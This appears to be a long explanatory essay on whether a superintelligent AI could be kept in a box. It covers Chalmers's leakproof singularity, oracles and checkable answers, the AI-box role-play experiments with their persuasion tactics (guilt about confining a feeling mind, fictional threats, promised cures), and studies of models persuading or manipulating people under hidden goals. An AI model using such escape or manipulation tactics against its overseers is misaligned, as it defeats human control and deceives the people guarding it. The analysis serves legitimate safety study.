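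The objection works for a prisoner with no information, but much less well for one that starts out well informed, which is when speed is most dangerous. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece, in 1952 without any bilingual text, mainly by thinking harder about inscriptions that other scholars also had. A prisoner that had read a great deal about people would already know how they tend to behave, and could use its 21 words a year to work out what kind of person it was dealing with.

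### The leakproof singularity

To keep an AI badly informed, Chalmers suggested first creating it in a simulated world, where it could do as it liked without acting directly on the real one. People could watch it in many situations and release it only if it seemed benign. If the simulated world's laws prevented anything from getting out, machines inside it could design better machines until one became superintelligent. Chalmers called this ideal a "leakproof singularity". One of his rules was "no red pills", after the pill that lets people leave the simulated world in the film *The Matrix*.

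Chalmers then argued that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". A simulated world is of no use or interest unless people outside at least look at it, and once they look, information has leaked out and affected them. These people can also open the box. If the AI can talk to them, it can describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save, including those of people who will otherwise die in the coming days. Chalmers thought a superintelligence would understand human psychology well enough to work out which messages would succeed. He cited role-plays in which people playing the AI have sometimes persuaded others to let them out.

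Refusing to talk to a superintelligence would not be enough to contain it. If it had read human texts, it could model its observers and behave in whatever way would make them want to release it, so its keepers would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. According to *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009), Chalmers told a conference in New York in October 2009 that this was the key to a controllable singularity, and that the simulated minds must not be able to see how their observers react. In his 2010 paper, he doubted that even this would work. Because people would have designed the simulated world, a superintelligence might learn about them from that world's quirks. He joked that its inhabitants might start an "unintelligent design" movement, looking for evidence of their creators' weaknesses. He thought they might find a way out even without such evidence,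 by acting on the mere possibility that somebody had designed them.

Chalmers is certainly right that watching a simulated world lets information out, but that information may not be enough to get the AI released. There must also be something the AI could say or do that would lead the particular people watching to open the box. Chalmers assumes that such a thing exists and that a superintelligence would find it. If it doesn't exist, no amount of intelligence will help, just as even a perfect chess player cannot checkmate with a lone king. His argument depends on what people would do, unlike a later claim that mathematics alone rules out guaranteed containment.

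The least convincing part of the argument is the suggestion that an AI could escape without knowing anything about its designers. Behavior that would delight some designers might terrify others, so an AI that knew nothing about its designers would have no reason to choose one behavior over another, though it might still escape by luck.

Chalmers thought that confining a superintelligence was almost certainly impossible, but that boxes were still useful because a simulated world could give people at least an initial period in which to study weaker AI safely. The speed and capacity of the computer running the simulation would also limit any intelligence explosion inside it, which he thought might not be a bad thing. If the early systems had undesirable properties, people could leave them isolated. He was reluctant to switch them off, because this would be a form of genocide if they were conscious.

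Martin Budden, a reader of Wood's blog, raised a difficulty that Chalmers's plan does not resolve. He thought a mind that developed without contact with people might be too alien to interact with and might regard them as its jailers. The simulation is meant to test whether the AI can be trusted with the real world, but its keepers cannot see how it treats people if it has never met any. They could add simulated people, but any realistic enough for a good test would teach the AI what real people are like.

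### Proofs, drugs and political advice

A superintelligence's answers are useful only if they change what somebody believes or does, and any answer that does this is also a way for the machine to influence people. The keepers of any box can make it safer by letting less out, but this also makes the machine less useful to them.

Stated this broadly, the dilemma would rule out even a pocket calculator, which changes what people do but cannot choose its answers. The danger from a boxed AI depends on how many different answers its keepers would accept and how much the consequences of those answers differ. Keepers who can tell a right answer from a wrong one leave the AI less room to steer them.

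Bostrom uses the word "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions. *From Superintelligence*, a page of notes on his 2014 book, lists several ways to restrict one. Its keepers might limit it to a single subject, such as mathematics, or let it answer only with yes, no, or a probability. Even an oracle that nobody trusts can be useful if its answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone offered 83 and 97 can check them in a minute. Self-Aware Systems' *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation* (2010), a set of slides on conflict between unequal agents, relies on the same fact. A weaker agent can set a stronger one a problem and refuse to cooperate unless it finds the solution, because the weaker agent can easily check the answer.

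Formal proofs suit this approach best. Nobody has read all of Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians can rely on the result because the Lean community's programs have checked every step. If the checker is sound and people have stated the theorem correctly, a superintelligence cannot get a false theorem past it, however clever or persuasive it is. It can only choose whether to supply a proof and which valid proof to supply.

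But people usually want more from a proof than confirmation that a theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede objected to the Riemann proof because it gave people no insight. To get it, mathematicians would have to study the proof or ask the AI to explain it, and they would then be reading the work of an author whose intentions they don't know. It would be safest for the checker to report only that the proof is valid, but mathematicians would find this the least satisfying option.

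A correct answer can also do harm. *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay critical of question-answering AIs, or oracles, warns that people would use powers no human could have invented to serve "merely human strategies". It also asks whether the AI would care about the consequences of its answers and warn its users about them. A proof checker can show that a theorem is true, but not that people will use it wisely. This is a good reason to be careful with oracles, but not evidence that a box would fail, because people would do the damage while the AI stayed inside.

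A drug design is harder to check. Researchers can test the drug on animals and then on volunteers, but trials take years and mainly reveal the effects that somebody thought to look for. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a safe sedative in 1957. By the time it withdrew the drug in 1961, thousands of children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant had been born with severe birth defects. The company hadn't intended this harm, but a superintelligence with aims of its own could deliberately design a drug with effects its keepers had not imagined. Trials would still be worth running because they would rule out many bad designs, but passing them would give much less assurance than a proof checker gives.

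A government can check almost nothing about political advice before following it. If it cuts taxes on an AI's recommendation, it cannot run the same ten years again without the cut. If the economy does badly, the AI can give plausible reasons why the economy would otherwise have done worse. A long record of good advice doesn't prove that the AI is honest, because a dishonest AI waiting for a more important decision would have one too.

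Restricting an AI to answers that people can check is a good reply to Vinge and Chalmers where formal proof is possible, and a weaker one elsewhere. Formal proof covers more of intellectual life than it seemed to in 1993, since AI systems have now settled famous mathematical problems in a form that computers can verify. But competition would push developers to accept answers that nobody can check. Vinge made this point about rules built into a machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that people would favour the rivals. A company that let its AI supply only proofs would have the same trouble competing with one that let its AI run the business.

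Drexler has continued to look for a way round the dilemma. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he explored strategies for "safe access to superintelligent problem-solving capabilities". In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he returns to using several AI systems. He argues that people can readily prevent superintelligent oracles from colluding, and could therefore use them even on problems of AI safety. If that is right, people would not have to check every drug design themselves, because one AI could look for flaws in another's work.

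How much it helps to use several AI reviewers depends on how independent they are. Suppose each of three reviewers has a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, all three will miss it one time in ten, so the second and third add nothing. And if all three would prefer the flaw to go unnoticed, their approval is no evidence of safety. Drexler called for diverse designs in 1986, but developers who train their systems by similar methods on much the same text will not get much diversity.

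### An AI that has never heard of people

The keepers might have more success controlling what goes into the box, because an AI that knows nothing about people cannot tailor an appeal to them. Chalmers feared that a superintelligence would work out what it needed from the quirks of its world, but the short post *Side-channels* argues that careful keepers could prevent this.

A program whose results depend only on the inputs its keepers give it would do exactly the same thing in any universe where it received those inputs. The post recommends inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus minds made of organosilicon had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, a 1913 picture of the atom that physicists later abandoned. The AI could not then tell which universe it was in.

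Probability theory shows why greater intelligence wouldn't help. Let *x* be everything the AI has received. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that people built it rather than octopuses are

P(people | *x*) / P(octopuses | *x*) = [P(people) / P(octopuses)] × [P(*x* | people) / P(*x* | octopuses)].

The first ratio on the right is the odds before the AI has received any input. The second is how much more likely the inputs are if people chose them than if they didn't. If the inputs are equally likely either way, the second ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even if a superintelligence does the calculation perfectly.

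In practice the ratio would not be exactly 1. A commenter on the post replied that every small design decision reveals a few bits of information, and that these add up. Twenty independent clues, each twice as likely in a human world as in an octopus one, would shift the odds by a factor of about a million, which is 20 bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so the AI would have learned about as much as it could from twenty letters of English. It might be fairly sure that octopuses didn't build it and still have no idea what would persuade a gatekeeper.

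This is the best theoretical case for a box, and it seems right about what an AI can learn. The AI could still influence people, though, and the post accepts that if its output reaches them, the effects on their minds may be hard to avoid or even notice. But the AI would be acting blindly, which is far less worrying than what Vinge and Chalmers had in mind.

But such an AI would have few uses. The post's main example is a program that learns Go by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. It also suggests training an AI on a simulation of randomly shaped objects that obey Newton's laws, which would be more useful to engineers but somewhat riskier. The AI could probably do a lot of abstract mathematics, though it could learn something about people's interests from the problems they chose. To design a drug, it would have to know real chemistry and a lot about the human body, though perhaps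 nothing about conversation. To give political advice, it would have to know how people think, which is what its keepers wanted to hide. Restricting an AI's inputs, like restricting its outputs, therefore makes it safer but less useful.

Today's language models are the opposite of the octopus-proof AI. They learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote, including novels, sales pitches, apologies and essays about how an AI might get out of a box. *Side-channels* concedes that developers train on enormous collections of web pages without any of the care it recommends. Removing a few subjects would not fix this, because even without psychology textbooks, the novels would still show how people flatter, threaten and forgive one another.

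A superintelligence descended from these models would therefore have learned from human writing before its keepers asked it anything, so they could not rely on its ignorance to help confine it. In Vinge's analogy, the prisoner would have had a library from the start. Developers could still build systems that learn without human writing, as AlphaZero did, but those systems would not understand requests in plain English.

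## What happened in the AI-box experiments, and what do they show?

The role-plays that Chalmers cited began with a 10-dollar bet. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky kept meeting people who wanted to seal an AI in its computer until it had convinced them it was safe. He argued that a superhuman AI would talk them into releasing it, and they replied that nothing it said could change their minds once they had decided. He therefore offered to play the AI himself in a private text chat, and to pay his opponent if he failed to get out.

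In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the first two results to a mailing list on 6 July 2002. His message opens with an imaginary argument. One person thinks a mind both faster and better than a human one could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The other can't imagine anything even such a mind could say to persuade him. When a reader called the exercise ridiculous, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that its point was to show that people like the second speaker are wrong.

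A single release refutes the second speaker's claim, at least for that gatekeeper, because a superintelligence could presumably manage whatever a human player had managed. It doesn't prove the first speaker's claim, which is much broader because it concerns what a superhuman mind could do to whoever sits at the terminal.

Yudkowsky's opponents also took a weaker position than they needed to, because they planned to release the AI once it convinced them it was safe. Keepers who wanted only answers and never meant to open the box would be harder to persuade.

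### The rules

The only agreed rules in the first two games were that the players would talk for at least two hours and keep everything except the result secret. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol, which later players have adapted.

The gatekeeper must keep talking to the AI for the agreed time, but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI player may lie and manipulate. The rules forbid only real-world rewards and threats, so the AI can promise the gatekeeper anything within the role-play, but the person playing it can't offer a real 100 dollars.

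The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release it doesn't count, and neither does handing over a Trojan horse, such as a blueprint for a nanotechnology machine that a real AI could use to escape.

The AI player decides the result of any test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players then treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player says what the code looks like. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed and carry on talking. The gatekeeper does not have to be swayed by any of this.

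A single gatekeeper has both the power and the right to release the AI, and may not consult friends or make the AI talk to a committee. The gatekeeper also has the final say in any dispute about the rules. Yudkowsky saw this final say as the main protection against cheating, because the AI hasn't won until the gatekeeper publicly admits letting it out.

In theory, the gatekeeper can hardly lose. One sceptic on an internet forum said he could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. Yudkowsky accepted this imbalance because he wanted to settle a disputed question, and a game that the AI could never win would also have settled it.

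### Three releases in five games

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 and would have received 10 dollars for keeping the AI in, but he let it out. David McFadzean played for 20 dollars in July. He knew about Russell's game and still thought nothing could persuade him, but he let the AI out as well. Yudkowsky (2002) told a member of the mailing list that McFadzean's game took about four hours, so McFadzean could have stopped halfway through and collected his money.

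People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he reported that he had played three more games at these higher stakes, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He was therefore released in three of his five games as the AI. He revealed only one thing about his method, that he had used no bribes or clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

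Russell Wallace was one of the two gatekeepers who beat Yudkowsky. A hostile wiki article, *AI-box experiment*, quotes Wallace as saying that he seriously considered whether to let the AI out, "but at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

### The imitators

Justin Corwin played the AI far more often than Yudkowsky. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, says that he played 26 games and got out in many but not all of them. He set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. Corwin's games are therefore less open to the objection that only people fascinated by the subject volunteered, but he could choose people he expected to persuade.

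A LessWrong user called Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013 and tried again that September. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, against a player called SoundLogic. The second game used stricter rules, which barred gatekeepers from answering every message with "k" or looking at Facebook during play. Tuxedage still advised that a gatekeeper should win by default and that any exception was a "statistical anomaly".

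Tuxedage then played the AI against two gatekeepers who paid 300 dollars each, with more to pay if they lost, and failed to get out either time. Tuxedage writes in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that the AI's chances had seemed to be 90 percent in one game and 85 percent in the other. If those estimates were right, the chance of losing both games was only 1.5 percent. Tuxedage claims a record of three wins and three losses, but this includes wins as the gatekeeper. Only one of Tuxedage's four games as the AI ended in a release.

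Both of the winning gatekeepers came away less confident than before. One, Alexei, had given the AI a 2 percent chance of winning and said afterwards that he had come close to losing a couple of times. The other, who stayed anonymous, had put the chance below 1 percent. They recognised Tuxedage's main strategy only just in time, and thought there was a large chance they would have given in if they hadn't read Tuxedage's earlier posts. This suggests that training real gatekeepers on earlier attempts might help, though it would help less against an AI that invented new approaches.

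*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (datawitch, 2024) describes a more recent game, in which the LessWrong user datawitch lost to a housemate. Beforehand, datawitch was sure that nobody of roughly equal ability could win, and saw no reason to waste two hours on a certain result. The game was played without money at stake, lasted about four hours and ended with datawitch face down on the desk. The main lesson datawitch drew was "My mind is less defensible than I thought."

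Most players keep their logs secret, but pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, published one in which the AI won. The gatekeeper, a regular partner in online role-playing games, had put the AI's chance of winning at zero. The most effective argument was that it is cruel to keep a mind with feelings in isolation. A third person who reviewed the log counted the game as a win for the AI but thought the backstory might have helped. The players had agreed that competent engineers built the AI, which gave the gatekeeper some reason to trust it.

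The gatekeeper released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes. At the start, pinkgothic had announced that the AI would lose if it was still in the box after two and a half hours. By those terms the gatekeeper had already won, but he had forgotten to look at the clock.

McFadzean and datawitch also gave in after the required time had passed. Ending every conversation on time would have kept the AI in the box in all three games. Alexei had to leave as soon as his time was up, and Tuxedage suspected that a longer game would have ended with the AI's release. A time limit would protect real keepers less, because they would presumably come back the next day to ask more questions. If each day's conversation carried a 1 percent risk of release, the risk over a year would be 97 percent.

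Other AI players have lost by a wider margin. In 2022, one warned the gatekeeper that a computer program was about to send line after line of the most disgusting text on the internet, and that it would stop only if he released the AI. No such program existed. The gatekeeper typed "Acknowledged" and waited until the AI player ran out of ideas and forfeited.

### What five games can establish

Yudkowsky himself called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and a short calculation bears him out. Suppose that each of his five games had the same chance *p* of ending in release, and that no result affected another. The chance of three or more releases is then

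10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

Yudkowsky got out in three of five games. The exact 95 percent interval for *p*, the chance of release in each game, runs from about 0.147 to about 0.947. At the lower end, three or more releases would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. At the upper end, three or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. His record is therefore compatible with a player who gets out about one time in seven, and also with one who almost always gets out.

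The true uncertainty is greater, because the five games were not alike. In the first two, Yudkowsky played against people who favoured boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded to let it out. The later gatekeepers seemed to him merely curious. He also chose his opponents, so even a precise success rate would apply only to people like them.

He won both of the cheap games but only one of the three expensive ones. This record is weak evidence that people resist when real money is at stake, although some readers have drawn that conclusion and it may be true. If money made no difference and three of the five games ended in release, there would be a 30 percent chance (3/5 × 2/4) that both cheap games were among those three.

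Counting published games would not solve the problem, since players are more likely to write up a surprising result. One reader who commented on datawitch's account said they had won as the gatekeeper and never reported it, and wondered how many others had done the same. If the AI won 5 games out of 100, and players published all of its wins but only a tenth of its losses, readers would see 5 wins and about 10 losses. They might then conclude that the AI gets out a third of the time.

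A few honest reports are still enough to establish the more modest conclusion that people who can't think of anything that would persuade them to release the AI have learned very little about whether somebody else could. Alexei reached this conclusion even though he won. McFadzean, datawitch and pinkgothic's partner were all confident that they would not release the AI, and all three did. SoundLogic hadn't been able to imagine what kind of argument might work. These reports seriously weaken the case of the people Yudkowsky was arguing with in 2002, who were confident because they couldn't imagine an argument that would persuade them.

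### Secrecy

Critics of the early games usually object that only the participants know what happened. When a member of the mailing list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky (2002) refused because he expected readers to say that they wouldn't have been convinced. He wanted to make it harder for people who favoured boxing to believe that they couldn't be persuaded.

Yudkowsky predicted the reaction correctly. When pinkgothic published a log 13 years later, the first commenter to discuss it wrote that someone worried about a dangerous AI would never do what the gatekeeper did. But the same commenter found the log very convincing about a real AI, because even if one gatekeeper held out, someone else would release the AI. Another commenter thought publication did far more than secrecy to make an escape seem plausible. The one detailed log of a win by the AI persuaded some readers, which suggests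 that Yudkowsky gave up useful evidence by keeping his own logs secret.

Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out that the gatekeepers had motives a real gatekeeper wouldn't have. The AI player might have argued that people would take the danger of AI more seriously if the gatekeeper reported a release. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's concerns might well have agreed, and this would show nothing about a real box. Yudkowsky says he didn't violate the spirit of the experiment, but he might not consider this argument a violation, since the protocol permits almost any argument.

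The wiki article goes further and says that Yudkowsky beat his own followers and lost to outsiders. Wallace's comment at least shows that one of the winners took the question seriously. But five games are too few to settle whether the article is right, and "follower" is an imprecise category.

Outsiders could check a game even if the conversation stays private. Before it starts, members of the public could ask the gatekeeper why the AI should stay in the box. The cryptographer Hal Finney proposed this in July 2002, and Yudkowsky promised to suggest it the next time he played. Afterwards, someone both players trust could read the log and report whether outside motives had affected the game. Tuxedage did some of this by letting Alexei read the log of the anonymous gatekeeper's game. Alexei confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

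Keeping the conversations private has a practical purpose. One of the players in datawitch's game said the conversation would have been different if they had expected to publish it. A gatekeeper who expected an audience would also be less likely to release the AI because they would have a reputation to protect, a concern that might not apply in a secret laboratory.

### Pretending that the world is at stake

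Russell and McFadzean risked 10 or 20 dollars, whereas real gatekeepers might be risking everyone's lives, and fear should make them more careful. The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's third game, the only one to release him for high stakes, later said he had intended not to care about the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive outside the game.

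Another sceptic, commenting on datawitch's account, offered to play the gatekeeper and bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make him release the AI. He predicted that no one would accept. At those odds, an AI player with more than a one in eleven chance of winning would profit on average.

Raising the stakes also distorts the experiment. A gatekeeper with 10,000 dollars on the game has a reason to refuse even if the AI has persuaded them that releasing it would be best for the imaginary world. A real gatekeeper persuaded of the same thing would have no such reason, and might feel a duty to open the box. A game with no money at stake can be more realistic in this respect, if the gatekeeper can imagine being in the situation.

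Real stakes would also help the AI. In a game, the gatekeeper knows that the cure for cancer is fictional and that nobody will die if the AI stays in the box. A real AI might already have produced one working cure and be offering another that a relative of the gatekeeper needs.

Another commenter on datawitch's account compared the game to prison, where inmates talk to guards every day and almost never talk their way out. Prisons probably provide better evidence about human persuasion than any role-play, since they involve far more conversations and the guards could lose their real jobs. But this evidence is limited to human prisoners, and prisons don't leave one guard alone with a prisoner and the only key.

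### One gatekeeper, no colleagues

Yudkowsky used a lone gatekeeper because he was testing a claim about a single mind. That design suits the claim but leaves out most of the precautions a sensible laboratory would take.

SoundLogic's game shows how much a delay might matter. When another user asked whether SoundLogic still thought letting the AI out was the right decision, SoundLogic wanted about a week to be sure, and later answered "After a fair bit of thought, I don't." SoundLogic described going through a phase of wanting to let the AI out. If a real release had required a week's delay and a second signature, SoundLogic would probably have cancelled it. A delay can't have this effect in the game, because the week passes in a single line and the gatekeeper is still in the same state of mind.

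In another game, the gatekeeper imitated a bureaucracy. He told the AI that the law forbade a test, or that he had to check with somebody, then came back with more questions. The AI player complained that everything took three times as long, and time ran out. By then, the imaginary officials had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and, after engineers inspected them, had released nanobots of its design into the atmosphere. The gatekeeper won under the protocol, but the same concessions outside the game might have ended the world.

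Such an escape shows how the rules restrict the AI player. A real AI does not need anyone to sincerely decide to release it if it can get what it wants through a harmless-looking request or an engineer's mistake. It might also lack the scruples of the people who have played it. Tuxedage kept one tactic as a last resort because even thinking about using it was uncomfortable, and SoundLogic said it would have worked if Tuxedage had done it right.

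Having several gatekeepers could make the box much safer or much weaker, depending on who has the authority to open it. Suppose there are five, each equally likely to give in, independently of the others.

| Chance that each gatekeeper gives in | Release if any one of the five can open the box | Release if all five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10 percent | 41 percent | 1 in 100,000 |
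| 60 percent | 99 percent | 8 percent |

The middle row shows that an AI able to persuade some people may still fail against some arrangements of them. Gatekeepers who each resist nine times out of ten are a poor defence if any one of them can open the box, but a very good one if they must all agree to open it. Gatekeepers as persuadable as Yudkowsky's opponents (last row) would still release the AI in one case out of thirteen, even if the vote had to be unanimous.

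The figures in the right-hand column are too optimistic, because real gatekeepers would not be independent. They would talk to one another, and once three had given in, they would help the AI persuade the rest. A superintelligence might also find an argument that works on almost everyone, in which case five signatures would offer little more protection than one. The experiments cannot show whether such an argument exists, because the people who played the AI tailored their approach to one person at a time. Tuxedage blamed the loss to Alexei mainly on misreading Alexei's personality.

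Yudkowsky saw in 2002 that committees needed separate tests. He suggested a game in which the AI must persuade all the members or a majority. In another, the AI can talk to each member secretly, and the members can tell one another the truth about these conversations or lie. He also proposed letting the AI win with a Trojan horse, as a real AI could, with a third person reading the chat to judge whether it had succeeded. He said he didn't have time for anything so complicated and left it to others.

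## How well can AI systems persuade people today?

In a text chat about politics, the best AI systems now change people's minds more than champion debaters do. Amateurs played the AI in the AI-box games, and their few wins and losses are weak evidence of what a machine could do. Researchers have since tested real AI systems on many thousands of people, measuring opinions, quiz answers, petition signatures and small donations, but not whether a guard would open a box.

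For years, studies of AI persuasion gave conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes some studies in which AI-written messages were at least as persuasive as human ones and others in which they were less persuasive, and attributes much of the variation to context. Many of these studies compared the AI with people who had no particular reason to try hard.

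### Talking people into wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for correct ones. 180 people worked alone. The rest discussed each question with a persuader, who was either another person or the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now more than two years old. For about half the questions, chosen at random, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded, and the quiz takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful.

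People working alone got 29.8 percent of the answers wrong. The error rate rose to 37.6 percent when a human persuader argued for the wrong answer, and to 44.9 percent when Claude did. Claude caused an extra mistake on about one question in seven, compared with about one in thirteen for the human persuaders.

These mistakes cost the quiz takers money, which is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than skilled people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, and the quiz takers thought they were choosing the right answer, whereas a gatekeeper told never to open the box would know that opening it was against the rules.

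The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first study, but it was better at arguing for wrong answers.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the most demanding comparison so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 people in total. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest were months old at the time, but their developers have since released stronger ones.

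The human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. Most returned for a second round after coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

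| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points on average, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

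All of this persuasion took place in writing, between strangers. That limitation matters less for the AI box than for elections, because a gatekeeper reading text on a screen is in much the same position, while voters also hear from friends and watch candidates speak.

### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information they provide. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI systems sent 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems no longer had an advantage over the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 percent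 of the variation in how far opinions moved.

This doesn't prove that the claims persuaded people, because the restriction changed the length, the speed and the number of claims at once. But whether the claims were true seems to have mattered little. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

Keepers of a box could use this result by allowing only short, slow replies. With today's systems, that would remove the AI's advantage over a first-rate debater, but the AI would still be as persuasive as one. A 55-word limit would also exclude nearly all useful proofs and drug designs.

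Several of the same researchers had already found the link with factual claims in a larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Telling models to use facts and evidence also made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 percent under the others. The errors were probably a side effect of producing so many claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

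### Training, tailoring and tricks

Developers can also train a model to persuade. In the 2025 project, the researchers built a second model that predicted how much each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for openly available models and about 0.6 points for the leading companies' own models. The method raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

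The evidence for tailoring arguments to the individual is weaker than early reports suggested. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 ten-minute debates with 900 people, using a model first released in 2023. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent. If a human would have brought 30 percent of people to a given level of agreement, GPT-4 would have brought about 44 percent. Without these facts, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human's.

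The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal facts than without them. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The correct *p*-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the experiment doesn't establish that the facts helped. In the much larger 2025 project, personal information added only 0.4 points on average.

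These experiments tested only shallow tailoring, based on a short survey. A boxed AI that had talked to the same gatekeeper for months would know far more about that person, including which arguments had nearly worked. The people who won AI-box games mostly relied on this kind of knowledge, and nobody has measured how much it would help a machine.

Psychological pressure has had mixed results. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The model had a hidden goal, such as steering someone towards a risky investment or a particular food supplement. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, when the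 researchers had told it to use them, and 8.8 percent did when they hadn't.

On public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards, but the more manipulative one did no better than the other. On health, the manipulative version changed more people's minds, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already held. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure. We therefore can't apply a success rate from a political chat to gatekeepers.

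### Are larger models more persuasive?

Larger models are more persuasive, but not by much. In the 2025 project, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. The relationship was clearest among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Size made no reliable difference among models whose developers had used their own methods for the final training. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different final training, were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the predicted gain from a hundred times as much computing power.

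Newer models have not been much more persuasive either. The best version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points in the 2025 project, and the mostly newer models in the contest with debaters averaged about 13, although the topics were different. In roughly the same period, AI systems made enormous progress in mathematics. Persuasion may improve more slowly, perhaps because a model can't test arguments on people thousands of times an hour, as it can with proofs.

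### From opinions to actions

A boxed AI would have to get its gatekeeper to act, which is different from changing the gatekeeper's opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations averaging seven minutes with models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Filling the conversation with information about the issue, which worked well for changing opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

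The two studies found no correlation between how far a type of conversation moved opinions and how many signatures it produced. This evidence is limited, because the first study compared only 15 types of conversation and the second only eight. With 15 types, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about –0.5 to 0.5. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a machine is as good at getting people to act as it is at changing their minds, or that it is harmless because it changes few minds.

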